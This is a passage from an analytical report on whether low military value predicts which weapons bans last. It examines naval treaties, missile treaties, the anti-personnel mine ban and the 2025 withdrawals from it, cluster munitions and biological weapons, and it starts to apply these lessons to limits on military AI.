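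Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 without Japan. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and lowered the limit on their guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16-inch guns if Japan or Italy did not sign. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

Between 1922 and 1934, Japan's aims changed more than the battleship did. In 1922 its government wanted good relations with Britain and the United States. Japan then occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. By 1934, officers who opposed the treaties dominated its navy. Japan now wanted to stop the United States from interfering with its expansion in China, which required a larger fleet than defending Japan did. The United States had also begun to build up to its treaty limits in 1934, after years of staying below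 them in cruisers and destroyers, so Japan's actual naval strength relative to the United States was about to decline.

Japan's expansion made each additional warship more valuable to Japan, as a supporter of the utility thesis could point out, but it also made warships more valuable to Britain and the United States, which still wanted to keep the limits. The three countries valued the same kind of ship but disagreed about the ratio between their fleets. Japan's dissatisfaction with its relative position therefore explains the end of the system better than the value of battleships does.

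Kato Tomosaburo had been right that Japan would lose an unrestricted naval race with the United States. In 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single act, far more than Japan could match.

### Missile treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and the two countries reduced this to one site each in 1974. Without limits, each side would probably have built more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. But the treaty is a weak example of restraint on a prized weapon. The United States closed its only site in 1976, within months after it became fully operational, partly because a large Soviet attack could easily have overwhelmed it.

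Scharre and Lamberth report that by 2001 the United States was worried about North Korea and Iran. A small defence could plausibly stop a few missiles from either country, so it was worth more than it had been against the Soviet arsenal. The United States left the treaty in 2002. This supports the utility thesis, because the limit ended when the weapon became more useful.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Both could keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft as a partial substitute. China had not joined and was free to build the banned missiles, and Russia began to complain about this in 2007. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. Scharre and Lamberth think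 some agreements between the two powers fell apart after the Cold War because of concerns about other countries.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without restrictions for the first time in more than 50 years, according to *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (Isachenkov, 2026).

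Russia says it will stay within New START's limits as long as the United States does. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had not formally replied to this offer when the treaty expired. An American official complained that the treaty had left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has more, and said the United States also wanted to address China's growing arsenal. China answered that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the two larger nuclear powers should cut their forces first.

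At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Whether a three-way limit looks acceptable depends on what it counts. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, an article by an arms control expert, gives these figures:

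| Country | Nuclear warheads | Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 (2023) | 659 (2022) |
| Russia | About 4,600 (2026) | 540 (2022) |
| China | More than 600 (2026) | About 492 (2025) |

China has about 16 percent as many warheads as the United States but about 75 percent as many deployed missiles and bombers. An equal limit on warheads would require deep American and Russian cuts or let China build several times as many as it has. Lewis instead proposes that each country promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the others do. None would have to give up any weapons, and they could count one another's missiles and bombers by satellite. China could still put more warheads on its missiles. Lewis presents the idea mainly as a way to gain time for talks.

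### Keeping the balance at a lower cost

A limit on a weapon can preserve the leading state's advantage, which a ban would remove. If two countries with 100 and 60 battleships cut them to 50 and 30, both save a great deal of money and the ratio stays the same. This helps explain why the United States, which refused to give up privateers in 1856 because it had few other ships, could accept limits on battleships in 1922. Péczeli (2024) writes in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that great powers have often used arms control to fix their advantages in place.

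Some kinds of cheating are also less dangerous under a limit than under a ban. Ten hidden missiles would add less than 2 percent to a force of 700, but they would give a country a monopoly if everyone else had destroyed theirs. Nuclear powers can therefore accept limits with much weaker inspections than they would need to go to zero. They also give up their least valuable weapons first, since the last hundred warheads in a large arsenal add much less to deterrence than the first hundred.

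Such limits have to specify how strong each country may be, but countries' relative wealth and their satisfaction with the balance change. Japan accepted 60 percent of American capital-ship tonnage when it feared losing a race and rejected that ratio when it wanted to dominate East Asia. China has less reason to accept a fixed share while its arsenal is growing. Any party to the naval treaties could also suspend most of the limits if it went to war. The treaties therefore show that states can limit weapons they value while they accept the balance between them, but not that such limits would survive a war.

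## Anti-personnel mines: what happened when their perceived value rose

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, five Mine Ban Treaty members that border Russia decided they might need anti-personnel mines after all, and in 2025 they gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. Of the cases in this report, this one comes closest to a natural experiment, because the weapon's perceived value rose while the treaty's text remained unchanged from 1997.

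An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes near it. Members of the treaty may not use, make, store or transfer such mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear. They may keep anti-tank mines. They may also keep Claymores, which spray steel balls in one direction, if a soldier sets them off rather than a tripwire. The marginal utility of an anti-personnel mine is therefore what it adds to a defence that already has anti-tank mines, Claymores, artillery and, more recently, drones.

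### The dispute over usefulness in the 1990s

In January 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked a panel of military experts about anti-personnel mines. The experts unanimously called them a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative, and blamed irregular forces for most of the civilian casualties. The ICRC still came out in favour of a total ban the following month. *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), its study of the military case for the weapon, covers 26 conflicts since 1940. The main author was Patrick Blagden, a former British Army engineer who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance.

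A historian searched major military libraries for published accounts of mine warfare. Blagden added his own observations from more than a dozen countries, and officers from several armies described their experience. Eight serving and retired officers agreed on the conclusions in February 1996, and by August 1997 a total of 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed them. The original eight had found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines played a major role in the outcome.

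| Conflict | What the study reports |
|---|---|
| Korea, 1951–53 | UN forces considered minefields vital to their positions, but massed Chinese infantry often passed through them |
| India and Pakistan, 1947–71 | Both armies mapped and cleared their minefields carefully; well-trained troops lost an estimated 1 to 3 percent of their men when breaching them |
| Rhodesia, 1974–80 | Guerrillas with shovels crossed a belt 25 metres wide in about two hours, and still got through after the army widened it to 2 kilometres |
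| Namibia, 1988 | South African engineers talked their commanders out of a 30-kilometre minefield that an enemy could have driven around in half an hour |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Iraq laid about 9 million mines; an American division that expected to need 18 hours to break through needed two |

These cases are good evidence that minefields rarely stop a determined attacker, but weaker evidence about how much they delay one, which is what armies mainly want from a minefield. Judging mines by their effect on the outcome of a whole war also set a high standard, as it does for gas. Historians had written very little about anti-personnel mines specifically, and Blagden could seldom separate their effect from that of the anti-tank mines laid beside them. The Red Cross had already taken its position before it commissioned the research.

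A 1994 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, commissioned by the Pentagon and quoted by the ICRC, is harder to dismiss as advocacy. It found anti-personnel mines much less useful than anti-tank mines. Anti-personnel mines would be highly valuable only if attackers got close to the defended positions, left their vehicles to assault on foot, and manoeuvred separately from their armour. The institute doubted that future wars would meet these conditions.

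Korea seemed the most likely exception. North Korea had a very large army near the border, and Seoul is only about 50 kilometres away. American and South Korean commanders wanted mines to slow a sudden attack until reinforcements arrived. They also argued that their minefields endangered few civilians, since most lay in or near a closed military zone. In *Landmines*, a report for the US Congress, Bruner and Hawkins (1998) noted that American doctrine gave the armed forces clear guidance on mine warfare. At the treaty negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for Korea. The other governments refused, and neither the United States nor South Korea joined the treaty.

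Evidence from the Korean War supports both sides of the argument over the military value of mines. Alfred Gray, a former head of the US Marine Corps, told the press in 1995 that he knew of no situation in that war in which American mines had channelled the enemy into a killing ground. When the front moved, minefields ended up in the wrong places, and some patrols became afraid to go beyond them. But the few hours' delay that mines can cause is worth more to a country whose capital is close to the border than to one that can retreat for hundreds of kilometres.

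Governments disagreed about the mines before the ban existed. By early 1996 Austria, Belgium, Canada, the Philippines and Switzerland had renounced them or suspended their use, having decided that the mines' limited value did not justify the human suffering they caused. Finland and Sweden still called them an essential defence against invasion. Blagden replied that any invader from the east would come mostly in armoured vehicles and have modern equipment for breaching minefields.

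### Results of the ban

Before the recent exits, about 85 percent of countries were members of the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Members had destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Finland and Poland, which joined in 2012, destroyed about a million each. By 2025, 31 members had finished clearing their territory. Croatia finished in February 2026, 31 years after its war ended.

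The treaty's effect on casualties is less clear. The Monitor's annual count fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, then rose to about 9,000 again in 2016 as wars spread in the Middle East. The 2026 edition lists 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the British mine-clearance charity MAG. These totals include victims of home-made mines and unexploded shells. Estimates from the 1990s were much higher, such as 2,000 victims a month, but the Monitor counts recorded cases, so comparing the two would exaggerate the treaty's success.

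Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602) accounted for half of the casualties in 2025, according to Monitor figures reported by ABC News. Neither country has joined the treaty. In Myanmar both the army and its opponents use mines widely. In Syria many of the victims were civilians returning home after the war.

Some states that never joined the treaty have also shown restraint. The Monitor's 2026 edition found new use by only four governments outside the treaty: Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. The United States barely used the mines after the Gulf War of 1991. It also kept a moratorium on exporting them for 32 years, until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*. This restraint is only modest evidence of a stigma, because most of the 35 or so states outside the treaty have not fought a war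 in which they needed to hold ground against infantry. Armed groups, which have fought such wars, laid new mines in 12 countries.

### Minefields in Ukraine

Russian forces have used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine has used them too, in violation of the treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Backsliding Landmines Endangers Civilian Lives* (2025). Soldiers have placed them by hand, fired them from rocket launchers and artillery, and dropped them from small drones.

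In the summer of 2023, deep Russian minefields slowed a Ukrainian offensive in the south, although the attacking brigades had Western tanks and mine-clearing vehicles. The 1991 Gulf War had suggested that such equipment would get through quickly, but in that war the American-led coalition controlled the air. In Ukraine, Russian artillery, helicopters and drones could hit the clearing vehicles as they worked, and Ukrainian engineers often had to clear paths by hand. Anti-personnel mines are useful against manual clearance because they make it dangerous to approach the anti-tank mines on foot. The 1996 study had considered such clearance unlikely in armoured warfare.

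The offensive is strong evidence that minefields can still delay a modern army, but much weaker evidence that adding anti-personnel mines makes a minefield more effective, because the fields also contained large numbers of anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows.

Russia's attacks provide better evidence. In November 2024 the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said the United States was sending Ukraine anti-personnel mines because Russian forces no longer led with armoured vehicles but with soldiers on foot who prepared the way for them. Those were nearly the conditions that the Institute for Defense Analyses had set out thirty years earlier. The United States had restricted its own use of the mines in 2022, so it had no general wish to promote them.

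The same war has also produced a substitute for mines, the drone. Its operator can watch a field and attack soldiers who cross it without leaving anything in the ground that might kill a farmer ten years later. In *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, Tollefsen and Evans argue that new technology and the realities of modern warfare have greatly reduced the mines' military relevance. Both head units at the ICRC, which has supported a ban since 1994. Their argument and Austin's can both be partly right, because infantry attacks make mines more useful while drones can replace them for some tasks. However, bad weather and electronic jamming can stop a drone but don't affect a simple mine.

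### Five states leave

In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) quotes them as wanting to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland would use every available option to strengthen its defence. In April, Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Finnish ministers and officers had argued since late 2024 that Russia's massed infantry attacks in Ukraine showed a need for anti-personnel mines.

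| State | Joined | Exit took effect | Land border with Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 | Yes |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 | Yes |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 | With Kaliningrad only |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 | Yes, about 1,340 km |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 | With Kaliningrad only |
| Norway | 1998 | Remains a member | Yes, about 200 km |

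No member had left before. The Arms Control Association calls the five exits the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

The treaty's rules gave the five governments a reason to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice, but if the state is at war by then, it remains bound until the war ends. A government that fears invasion and wants the mines must therefore leave while it is still at peace. None of the five had yet fought a war without the mines, so their withdrawals are evidence only of what they expected to need.

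The five states promised to stay true to their humanitarian principles, and Finland said it would use the mines humanely, according to ABC17 News. These statements suggest that mines still carry some stigma, but the stigma did not keep the five states in the treaty.

Ukraine was already at war and so could not withdraw. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that its circumstances had fundamentally changed since it joined in 2005. Landmine Monitor considers the suspension unlawful, and Switzerland decided in October 2025 to object formally. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025*, a yearly survey of mine clearance, counts both the suspension and Ukraine's use of mines as grave breaches. If other members accepted Ukraine's argument, any of them could suspend the ban in wartime, when it is meant to apply.

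### New production and American policy

Finland's army began planning to buy mines as soon as the country's exit took effect. It wants a million of them from Finnish manufacturers for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said about half a dozen Finnish companies could make them (Demokraatti, *Puolustusvoimat*, 2026). In October the army was still gauging their interest and had signed no contracts. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) links the plan to Russia's military build-up near NATO's northern members.

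Finland plans to buy about as many mines as it destroyed after joining the treaty. Because the treaty also banned stockpiles, Finland will not have any of the new mines until at least two years after leaving.

Poland's defence minister also said in 2025 that his government intended to restart production, and Lithuania plans to make mines too, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. But Estonia's defence minister said in March 2025 that the country had no plans to develop, store or use them. Estonia left the treaty to keep the option open and to show solidarity with its neighbours, so its exit is weak evidence that its army valued the mines.

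American policy has changed with almost every president. Bill Clinton hoped to join the treaty by 2006 if the armed forces could find alternatives, and George W. Bush dropped that aim. Barack Obama limited use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In December 2025 the Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cancelled Biden's restrictions and ordered a new policy without the geographic limit. The mines changed little over these years, and American forces were not fighting anywhere that depended on them, so the reversals reflect each administration's view of treaties and humanitarian harm at least as much as new military evidence.

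### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Cluster munitions often leave unexploded charges that later act much like mines. In March 2025 Lithuania, which had never owned any cluster munitions, became the first state to leave the 2008 treaty banning them. Its government argued that a small country preparing to defend itself against Russia should not rule out a weapon that covers a wide area, particularly when Russia used it freely in Ukraine. The United States had been supplying Ukraine with cluster shells since 2023.

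Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so Lithuania's exit brought it into line with its neighbours. Their refusals are informative because they date from years when war with Russia seemed unlikely. The four states gave up anti-personnel mines but kept the right to use cluster munitions, which can damage vehicles and artillery as well as kill infantry. The utility thesis would predict this choice if they considered cluster munitions harder to replace.

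MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) records 1,063 people killed or injured by these weapons in 2025, nearly 240 percent more than in 2024. About 87 percent of the 2025 casualties were civilians.

### Officers who still doubt the mines

Some of the strongest criticism of anti-personnel mines has come from soldiers. Ten officers from eight countries, including two retired officers from Ukraine, reviewed the 1996 study at a treaty conference in Nairobi in 2004, and the ICRC published their conclusions. They reaffirmed the study and called the mines as obsolete as the sword and the pike. Newer research had convinced them that the mines had a role, but one that armies could fill with other weapons or by using existing weapons differently.

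Their point about substitutes addresses marginal utility directly and is a better argument than the claim that mines never decided a war. But they met at an event held to promote the ban, long before large armies fought over minefields again in Europe. They also took the fact that no member was known to have given high priority to developing alternatives as proof that nobody needed any, though it could equally mean that most members expected no invasion.

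Human Rights Watch still maintains that the humanitarian harm will far outweigh any marginal military gain. The defence ministries of the five states presumably think the gain is larger, but in public they mostly discuss the threat from Russia and the freedom to choose weapons. They say much less about how many attacks the mines would stop that permitted weapons would not.

### Why Norway stayed

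The states may have left the treaty because fighting in Ukraine made the mines look more useful, because the danger from Russia grew, or because Russia's absence from the treaty began to matter.

Russia has never been a member of the treaty, so its absence alone cannot explain a change in 2025. The five states accepted a ban that did not bind their most likely enemy for between 13 and 22 years. The imbalance became important only once they thought they might have to fight. In 2025, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, described Russia as an aggressive neighbour that was outside the treaty and used mines ruthlessly.

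The growing threat explains the timing better. Finland's defence ministry already considered the mines essential in 1995, so the idea can hardly have come from the war in Ukraine. Finland gave them up in 2012, when it felt fairly safe, and wanted them back once it felt less safe, much as Japan did with guns. For Finland at least, the value of the mines seems to have depended more on the chance of invasion than on new evidence of how well they work.

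Norway also borders Russia, belongs to NATO and could draw the same lessons from Ukraine, but it stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he regretted Finland's decision to leave because weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. Norway's choice to stay is the clearest sign in this case that stigma can still influence an exposed state.

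Mines would also probably add less to Norway's defence than to that of the countries that left. Its border with Russia is about a seventh as long as Finland's and lies in the thinly populated far north, and it has more room to retreat than the Baltic states. Norway had also helped to create the treaty and hosted the negotiations, so it had more to lose politically by leaving. Military opinion in these countries may have differed even in the 1990s. Two retired Norwegian officers endorsed the 1996 study and nobody from Finland, Poland or the Baltic states did, although two signatures are weak evidence of what an army thinks. Because the comparison includes only one country that stayed, and that country differs from the leavers in so many ways, it cannot show whether Norway stayed because of the stigma attached to mines or because it had less military need for them.

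The five exits are also not independent tests. Four defence ministers recommended withdrawal together, Finland followed within weeks, and each departure made the next less conspicuous. A shared change of mood around the Baltic Sea could explain all five.

The 2025 border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia offers limited evidence from outside Europe. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines, which Cambodia denied, but both countries have stayed in the treaty. Each could use it to put pressure on the other, which Finland cannot do with Russia because Russia is not a member.

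Lebanon joined the treaty while the five were leaving, although it had recently been at war with Israel, which is not a member. A serious threat from a state outside the treaty was therefore not enough to make Lebanon want the mines. Its army was unlikely to stop an Israeli invasion with them, and the country has spent decades clearing mines left by earlier wars.

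## Does low military value predict which bans last?

Low military value seems to predict durability well in the seven cases, but the match is weaker evidence than it first appears, because small changes in classification weaken it and the surviving rules are also the simplest. The rules still in force cover expanding bullets, blinding lasers, chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines, which most of the states that banned them thought they could do without. The rules that failed covered submarines, bombers and battleships, which governments considered among their most important weapons.

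### When to judge a weapon's value

The utility thesis becomes circular when someone works out a weapon's value from the fate of the ban.

Writers on biological weapons have come close to this mistake. In his history of these weapons, Watts says they give attackers significant advantages because they are potent, make surprise easy and are extremely hard to defend against. But he explains states' acceptance of a ban by saying that the weapons never appeared to offer enough military advantage to count as effective. Ed Regis, who wrote a book on the American germ warfare programme, concluded that armies had not used such weapons on a large scale because they were "exceedingly poor weapons". He argued that they work too silently and slowly to shock an enemy into surrender. In *Biological warfare*, a review of Regis's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker replies that an invisible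 threat may be more frightening than a visible one. He thinks moral revulsion was a major reason for the restraint.

The remedy is to use only judgements of military value that armed forces made before the rule came under pressure, because they did not yet know whether it would last.

This choice changes how one classifies the bombing of cities, which achieved much less than governments had expected. Judged by its results, city bombing is a low-value method that states failed to restrain, which counts against the thesis, but it fits the thesis if value is judged by what governments expected beforehand.

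However, early estimates of a weapon's military value are often wrong, and they change. In a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic, a peace researcher at the University of Hamburg, distinguished rules that states make before a weapon's first use in battle from those they make while it is still new or after long and widespread use. States that act before the first use have the least evidence for estimating the weapon's value.

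Estimates of the military value of gas changed between 1899 and 1939. The delegates of 1899 had never seen a gas shell. By 1915, according to Scharre and Lamberth, armies were desperate to break the stalemate and did not yet know how little gas would help. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, and mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have strengthened that fear. By 1939 the main powers knew that gas would not transform a battle. A test of durability should use the last estimate before the rule came under pressure, which may be very different from the estimate when states signed.

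States can also disagree about a weapon's military value at the same time. In 1899 Lord Wolseley, the head of the British Army, encouraged his forces to explore dropping bombs from balloons, while other governments were content to give the method up for five years. A weapon's high value to one state can even help a ban, because it gives that state's rivals a reason to want the weapon banned. British commentators accused the other powers at The Hague of opposing the Dum Dum bullet for this reason.

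### How fragile the pattern is

Suppose a weapon's military value had no effect, and chance alone decided which four of the seven rules lasted. There are 35 ways to choose four rules from seven, and only one of them consists of the rules on the four low-value weapons. The probability of that result is therefore 1 in 35, or about 0.03.

The classifications of gas and the mine ban are both doubtful. Scharre and Lamberth consider gas useful, and Watts does not. Accounts of Britain's 1940 plans also differ. Some describe preparations to gas German troops as they landed, but Scharre and Lamberth say that planners preferred explosive bombs on the beaches and meant to use gas on ports that Germany had captured, where dockworkers would have no masks. The mine ban is doubtful because five states have left it.

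| Classification | Chance of a pattern at least this strong |
|---|---|
| Four low-value bans held, three high-value rules failed | 1 in 35 (0.03) |
| Gas counted as valuable | 4 in 35 (0.11) |
| Mine ban counted as failed | 4 in 35 (0.11) |
| Both changes | 13 in 35 (0.37) |
| City bombing counted as low-value because of its results | 5 in 35 (0.14) |

If gas counts as valuable, only three low-value weapons remain, and all three of their bans held. The fourth lasting rule could cover any of the four valuable weapons, so 4 of the 35 possible combinations include all three low-value weapons. If the mine ban also counts as failed, only three rules held, and two of them cover low-value weapons. Of the 35 possible combinations of three rules, 12 include exactly two low-value weapons and one includes all three, for a total of 13.

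Counting the mine ban as failed and mines as valuable, while leaving gas as it was, restores the perfect split, which has a 1 in 35 probability of arising by chance. This change needs evidence other than the departure of five states from the treaty, or the reasoning is circular. Finland's defence ministry called the mines essential in 1995, long before the country joined or left the treaty, so for Finland the higher rating doesn't depend on the withdrawal.

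Whether a ban appears to have lasted also depends on the date of the assessment. The ban on gas looked like a failure in 1918 and a success in 1945, and the mine ban would have counted as holding in 2021.

The calculation shows only that the pattern is fragile, because reclassifying two of the seven cases makes it look like it could easily happen by chance. None of these figures gives the probability that the thesis is true. The seven cases are not a random sample, since they are well known partly because writers have long used them to argue about why bans last. They are also not independent, since the submarine and bombing rules failed in the same war and among many of the same powers.

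### Complete bans and partial rules

The four rules that held are complete bans, while the three that failed allowed some use of the weapon or a certain quantity of it. Sorting the cases by type of rule therefore splits them exactly as sorting by military value does, with the same 1 in 35 probability of arising by chance. The seven cases alone cannot show whether the bans lasted because the weapons were of little use or because the rules were simple.

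Scharre and Lamberth's summary table covers many more cases, listing 44 attempts at arms control with the type of rule and whether it succeeded. It does not record the weapon's military value, so it can be used to test the argument about simple rules but not the utility thesis. Twenty of the entries have a known result and concern adopted rules on using weapons in war. The table lists the 1907 rule on bombing undefended towns as a ban, but this report counts that rule as a restriction because it allowed other bombing.

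| Type of rule | Entries | Mostly successful | Failed, short-lived or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban on use | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Restriction on use | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The difference is large, but less certain than it looks in the table. Five of the 13 successes concern poison, gas or disease, so they are closely related. Others cover weapons that hardly any army wanted, such as those whose fragments X-rays cannot detect.

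The three complete bans that did not last covered crossbows, gas projectiles and bombs from balloons. Each was about as simple as the bans that lasted. Crossbows were already effective when the Church supposedly banned them, Germany hoped in 1915 that gas would break the stalemate, and by 1907 several governments expected much more from aircraft. Complete bans therefore failed mainly where armies saw a use for the weapon. However, these are only three cases, and the crossbow ban may never have existed.

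Watts notes that states may reject a ban on a weapon but accept limits on its use. If a weapon's military value determines which kind of rule states adopt, it helps explain how simple the rule is, which in turn helps explain how long the rule lasts. Comparing only rules of the same type would then hide part of the effect of military value.

### Cases that separate value from simplicity

Separating the two explanations requires a complete ban on a valued weapon, a partial rule on a weapon of little use, or a weapon that has been subject to both kinds of rule.

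The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons meets none of these conditions. A lack of members cannot explain why it has worked less well than the laser ban, which belongs to the same parent treaty. By July 2024 the incendiary protocol had 116 members and the laser ban had 110, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Scharre and Lamberth report that Syria's government and Russia used incendiaries against civilians in Syria. They call the protocol's record mixed in their table, but elsewhere describe the 1980 rules on mines and incendiaries as a miserable failure.

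Incendiaries are more useful to armies than blinding lasers, and the rules on them are more complicated. The protocol is stricter about incendiaries dropped from aircraft than about those fired from the ground. It does not clearly cover white phosphorus, because the main purpose of white phosphorus is to make smoke. Israel used it in populated parts of Gaza in 2008 and 2009. Either the military value of incendiaries or the complicated rules could explain why the restrictions have worked poorly.

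Mines are more informative because states have tried both regulating and banning them. A 1980 protocol allowed armies to lay mines but required them to protect civilians, for example by fencing or marking minefields near towns. Scharre and Lamberth say that by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The complete ban of 1997 restrained its members much better until some of them began to fear a Russian attack. Because the weapon was the same, this comparison favours the argument for simple rules. But states chose whether to join the ban, and many that joined had little need for mines. The 110 million also includes mines laid by armies and rebels that the 1980 protocol did not bind.

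The 1899 declaration on balloons, by contrast, is good evidence that simplicity alone does not preserve a ban. The renewed version of 1907 was just as simple, but the expected value of air attack had risen, and Watts lists France, Germany, Japan and Russia among the parties to the first declaration that did not ratify the second. The case is weaker evidence about how bans fare in war, because the original ban expired before any of these states had to choose between keeping it and winning.

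### The disputed value of biological weapons

The ban on biological weapons comes closest to a complete ban on a weapon whose military value was seriously disputed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use. President Nixon renounced them altogether in November 1969, and in 1972 states agreed on a convention that banned making or storing them.

Before the United States renounced biological weapons, staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, concluded that lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility", partly because detecting an attack, striking back and infecting the target population would all take time. Weapons that only made people ill would offer a significant advantage mainly in a first strike on an unprepared enemy that could not escalate.

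American field trials, however, suggested that biological weapons could be militarily useful. *Issues in Science and Technology* describes 20 night-time tests in the Pacific in 1964, in which a bomber released infectious bacteria upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys. In the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious, which suggested that such an attack could reach a whole city's population. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) adds that American doctrine gave the lethal weapons a role in deterring and retaliating against a biological attack, and kept open the option of using the non-lethal ones first.

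Marginal utility can reconcile these findings. A weapon that can kill the people of a city adds little for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads but would add much more for a poor country with none, so the United States had a reason to discourage others from building it. Tucker finds it plausible that Nixon's renunciation was partly an attempt to persuade such countries that biological weapons were not worth the effort. That possible motive is a reason to distrust Nixon's public explanation, which stressed that the weapons were unpredictable and could cause global epidemics. The trials had shown that the weapons were fairly predictable, and none of the diseases in the American arsenal spread from person to person. The internal summary is better evidence because it was not meant to influence other countries.

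But the Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal, and it was building a second generation of biological weapons even as it signed the convention. Scharre and Lamberth report that this huge secret programme continued into the 1990s. Soviet leaders may have seen uses for the weapons that American officials did not. They may also have distrusted the American renunciation, since the convention had no inspections to verify it.

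The Soviet programme fits the prediction that states are more likely to cheat on a ban the more they value the weapon. It also shows that a simple, complete ban on possession can fail to restrain a major power when nobody can check compliance. But the Soviet Union did not use the weapons in a major war, so the ban on use fared better than the ban on production.

### Getting a ban adopted and keeping it

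The utility thesis combines the claim that low military value helps a weapons ban get adopted with the claim that it helps the ban last. An example with invented numbers shows that a list of lasting bans is not enough to distinguish between these claims.

| | Low-value weapons | High-value weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Bans that governments consider | 50 | 50 |
| Bans they adopt | 40 | 5 |
| Bans that last | 32 | 4 |

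In both columns, 80 percent of the adopted bans last, so in this example a weapon's military value affects only which bans governments adopt, not whether those bans last. Low-value weapons account for 32 of the 36 lasting bans, or 89 percent, because governments adopt more bans on them. Someone who looked only at those 36 would wrongly conclude that low value makes bans last.

The historical record has some of the same bias, because governments rejected bans on submarines, automatic rifles and bombers, and nobody knows how long those bans would have lasted. These rejections support the claim that governments are more likely to adopt bans on weapons of low military value, although the 1899 proposal to ban submarines failed when few governments thought submarines were important.

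Weapons whose value changed after states had adopted a rule provide better evidence about durability than the count of seven does, because each comparison involves the same weapon. Leading air powers stopped supporting the balloon ban as aviation advanced. Armies began firing small exploding projectiles at equipment despite the declaration of 1868. The United States left the treaty on missile defences when it wanted protection from smaller arsenals, and five states left the mine ban when they feared invasion. In each case restraint weakened after the weapon became more valuable to at least some of the states involved, which supports the claim that low military value predicts which bans last.

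Norway, by contrast, stayed in the mine treaty, and Britain gave up expanding rifle bullets in 1907 although its army had considered them necessary. Cases of restraint like these are probably harder to find, because a state that leaves a treaty has to announce it, while a state that wants a banned weapon but decides against using it may leave no public record. Historians know about the British gas plans of 1940 because they later found the officials' papers.

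## What the record implies for limits on AI

In the earlier cases, restraint usually weakened once a weapon became more valuable to some of the states that had given it up. Governments already value artificial intelligence (AI) highly, and they expect it to become more useful. If perceived value determines which limits last, AI should be among the hardest technologies to limit. But its uses range from software that predicts when a truck needs repair to drones that choose their own targets, and a state could give up one use and keep the rest.

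### How highly governments value AI

In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy to make the US armed forces "AI-first". He argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. The Pentagon had asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, the first year it gave them their own budget line. It is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes.

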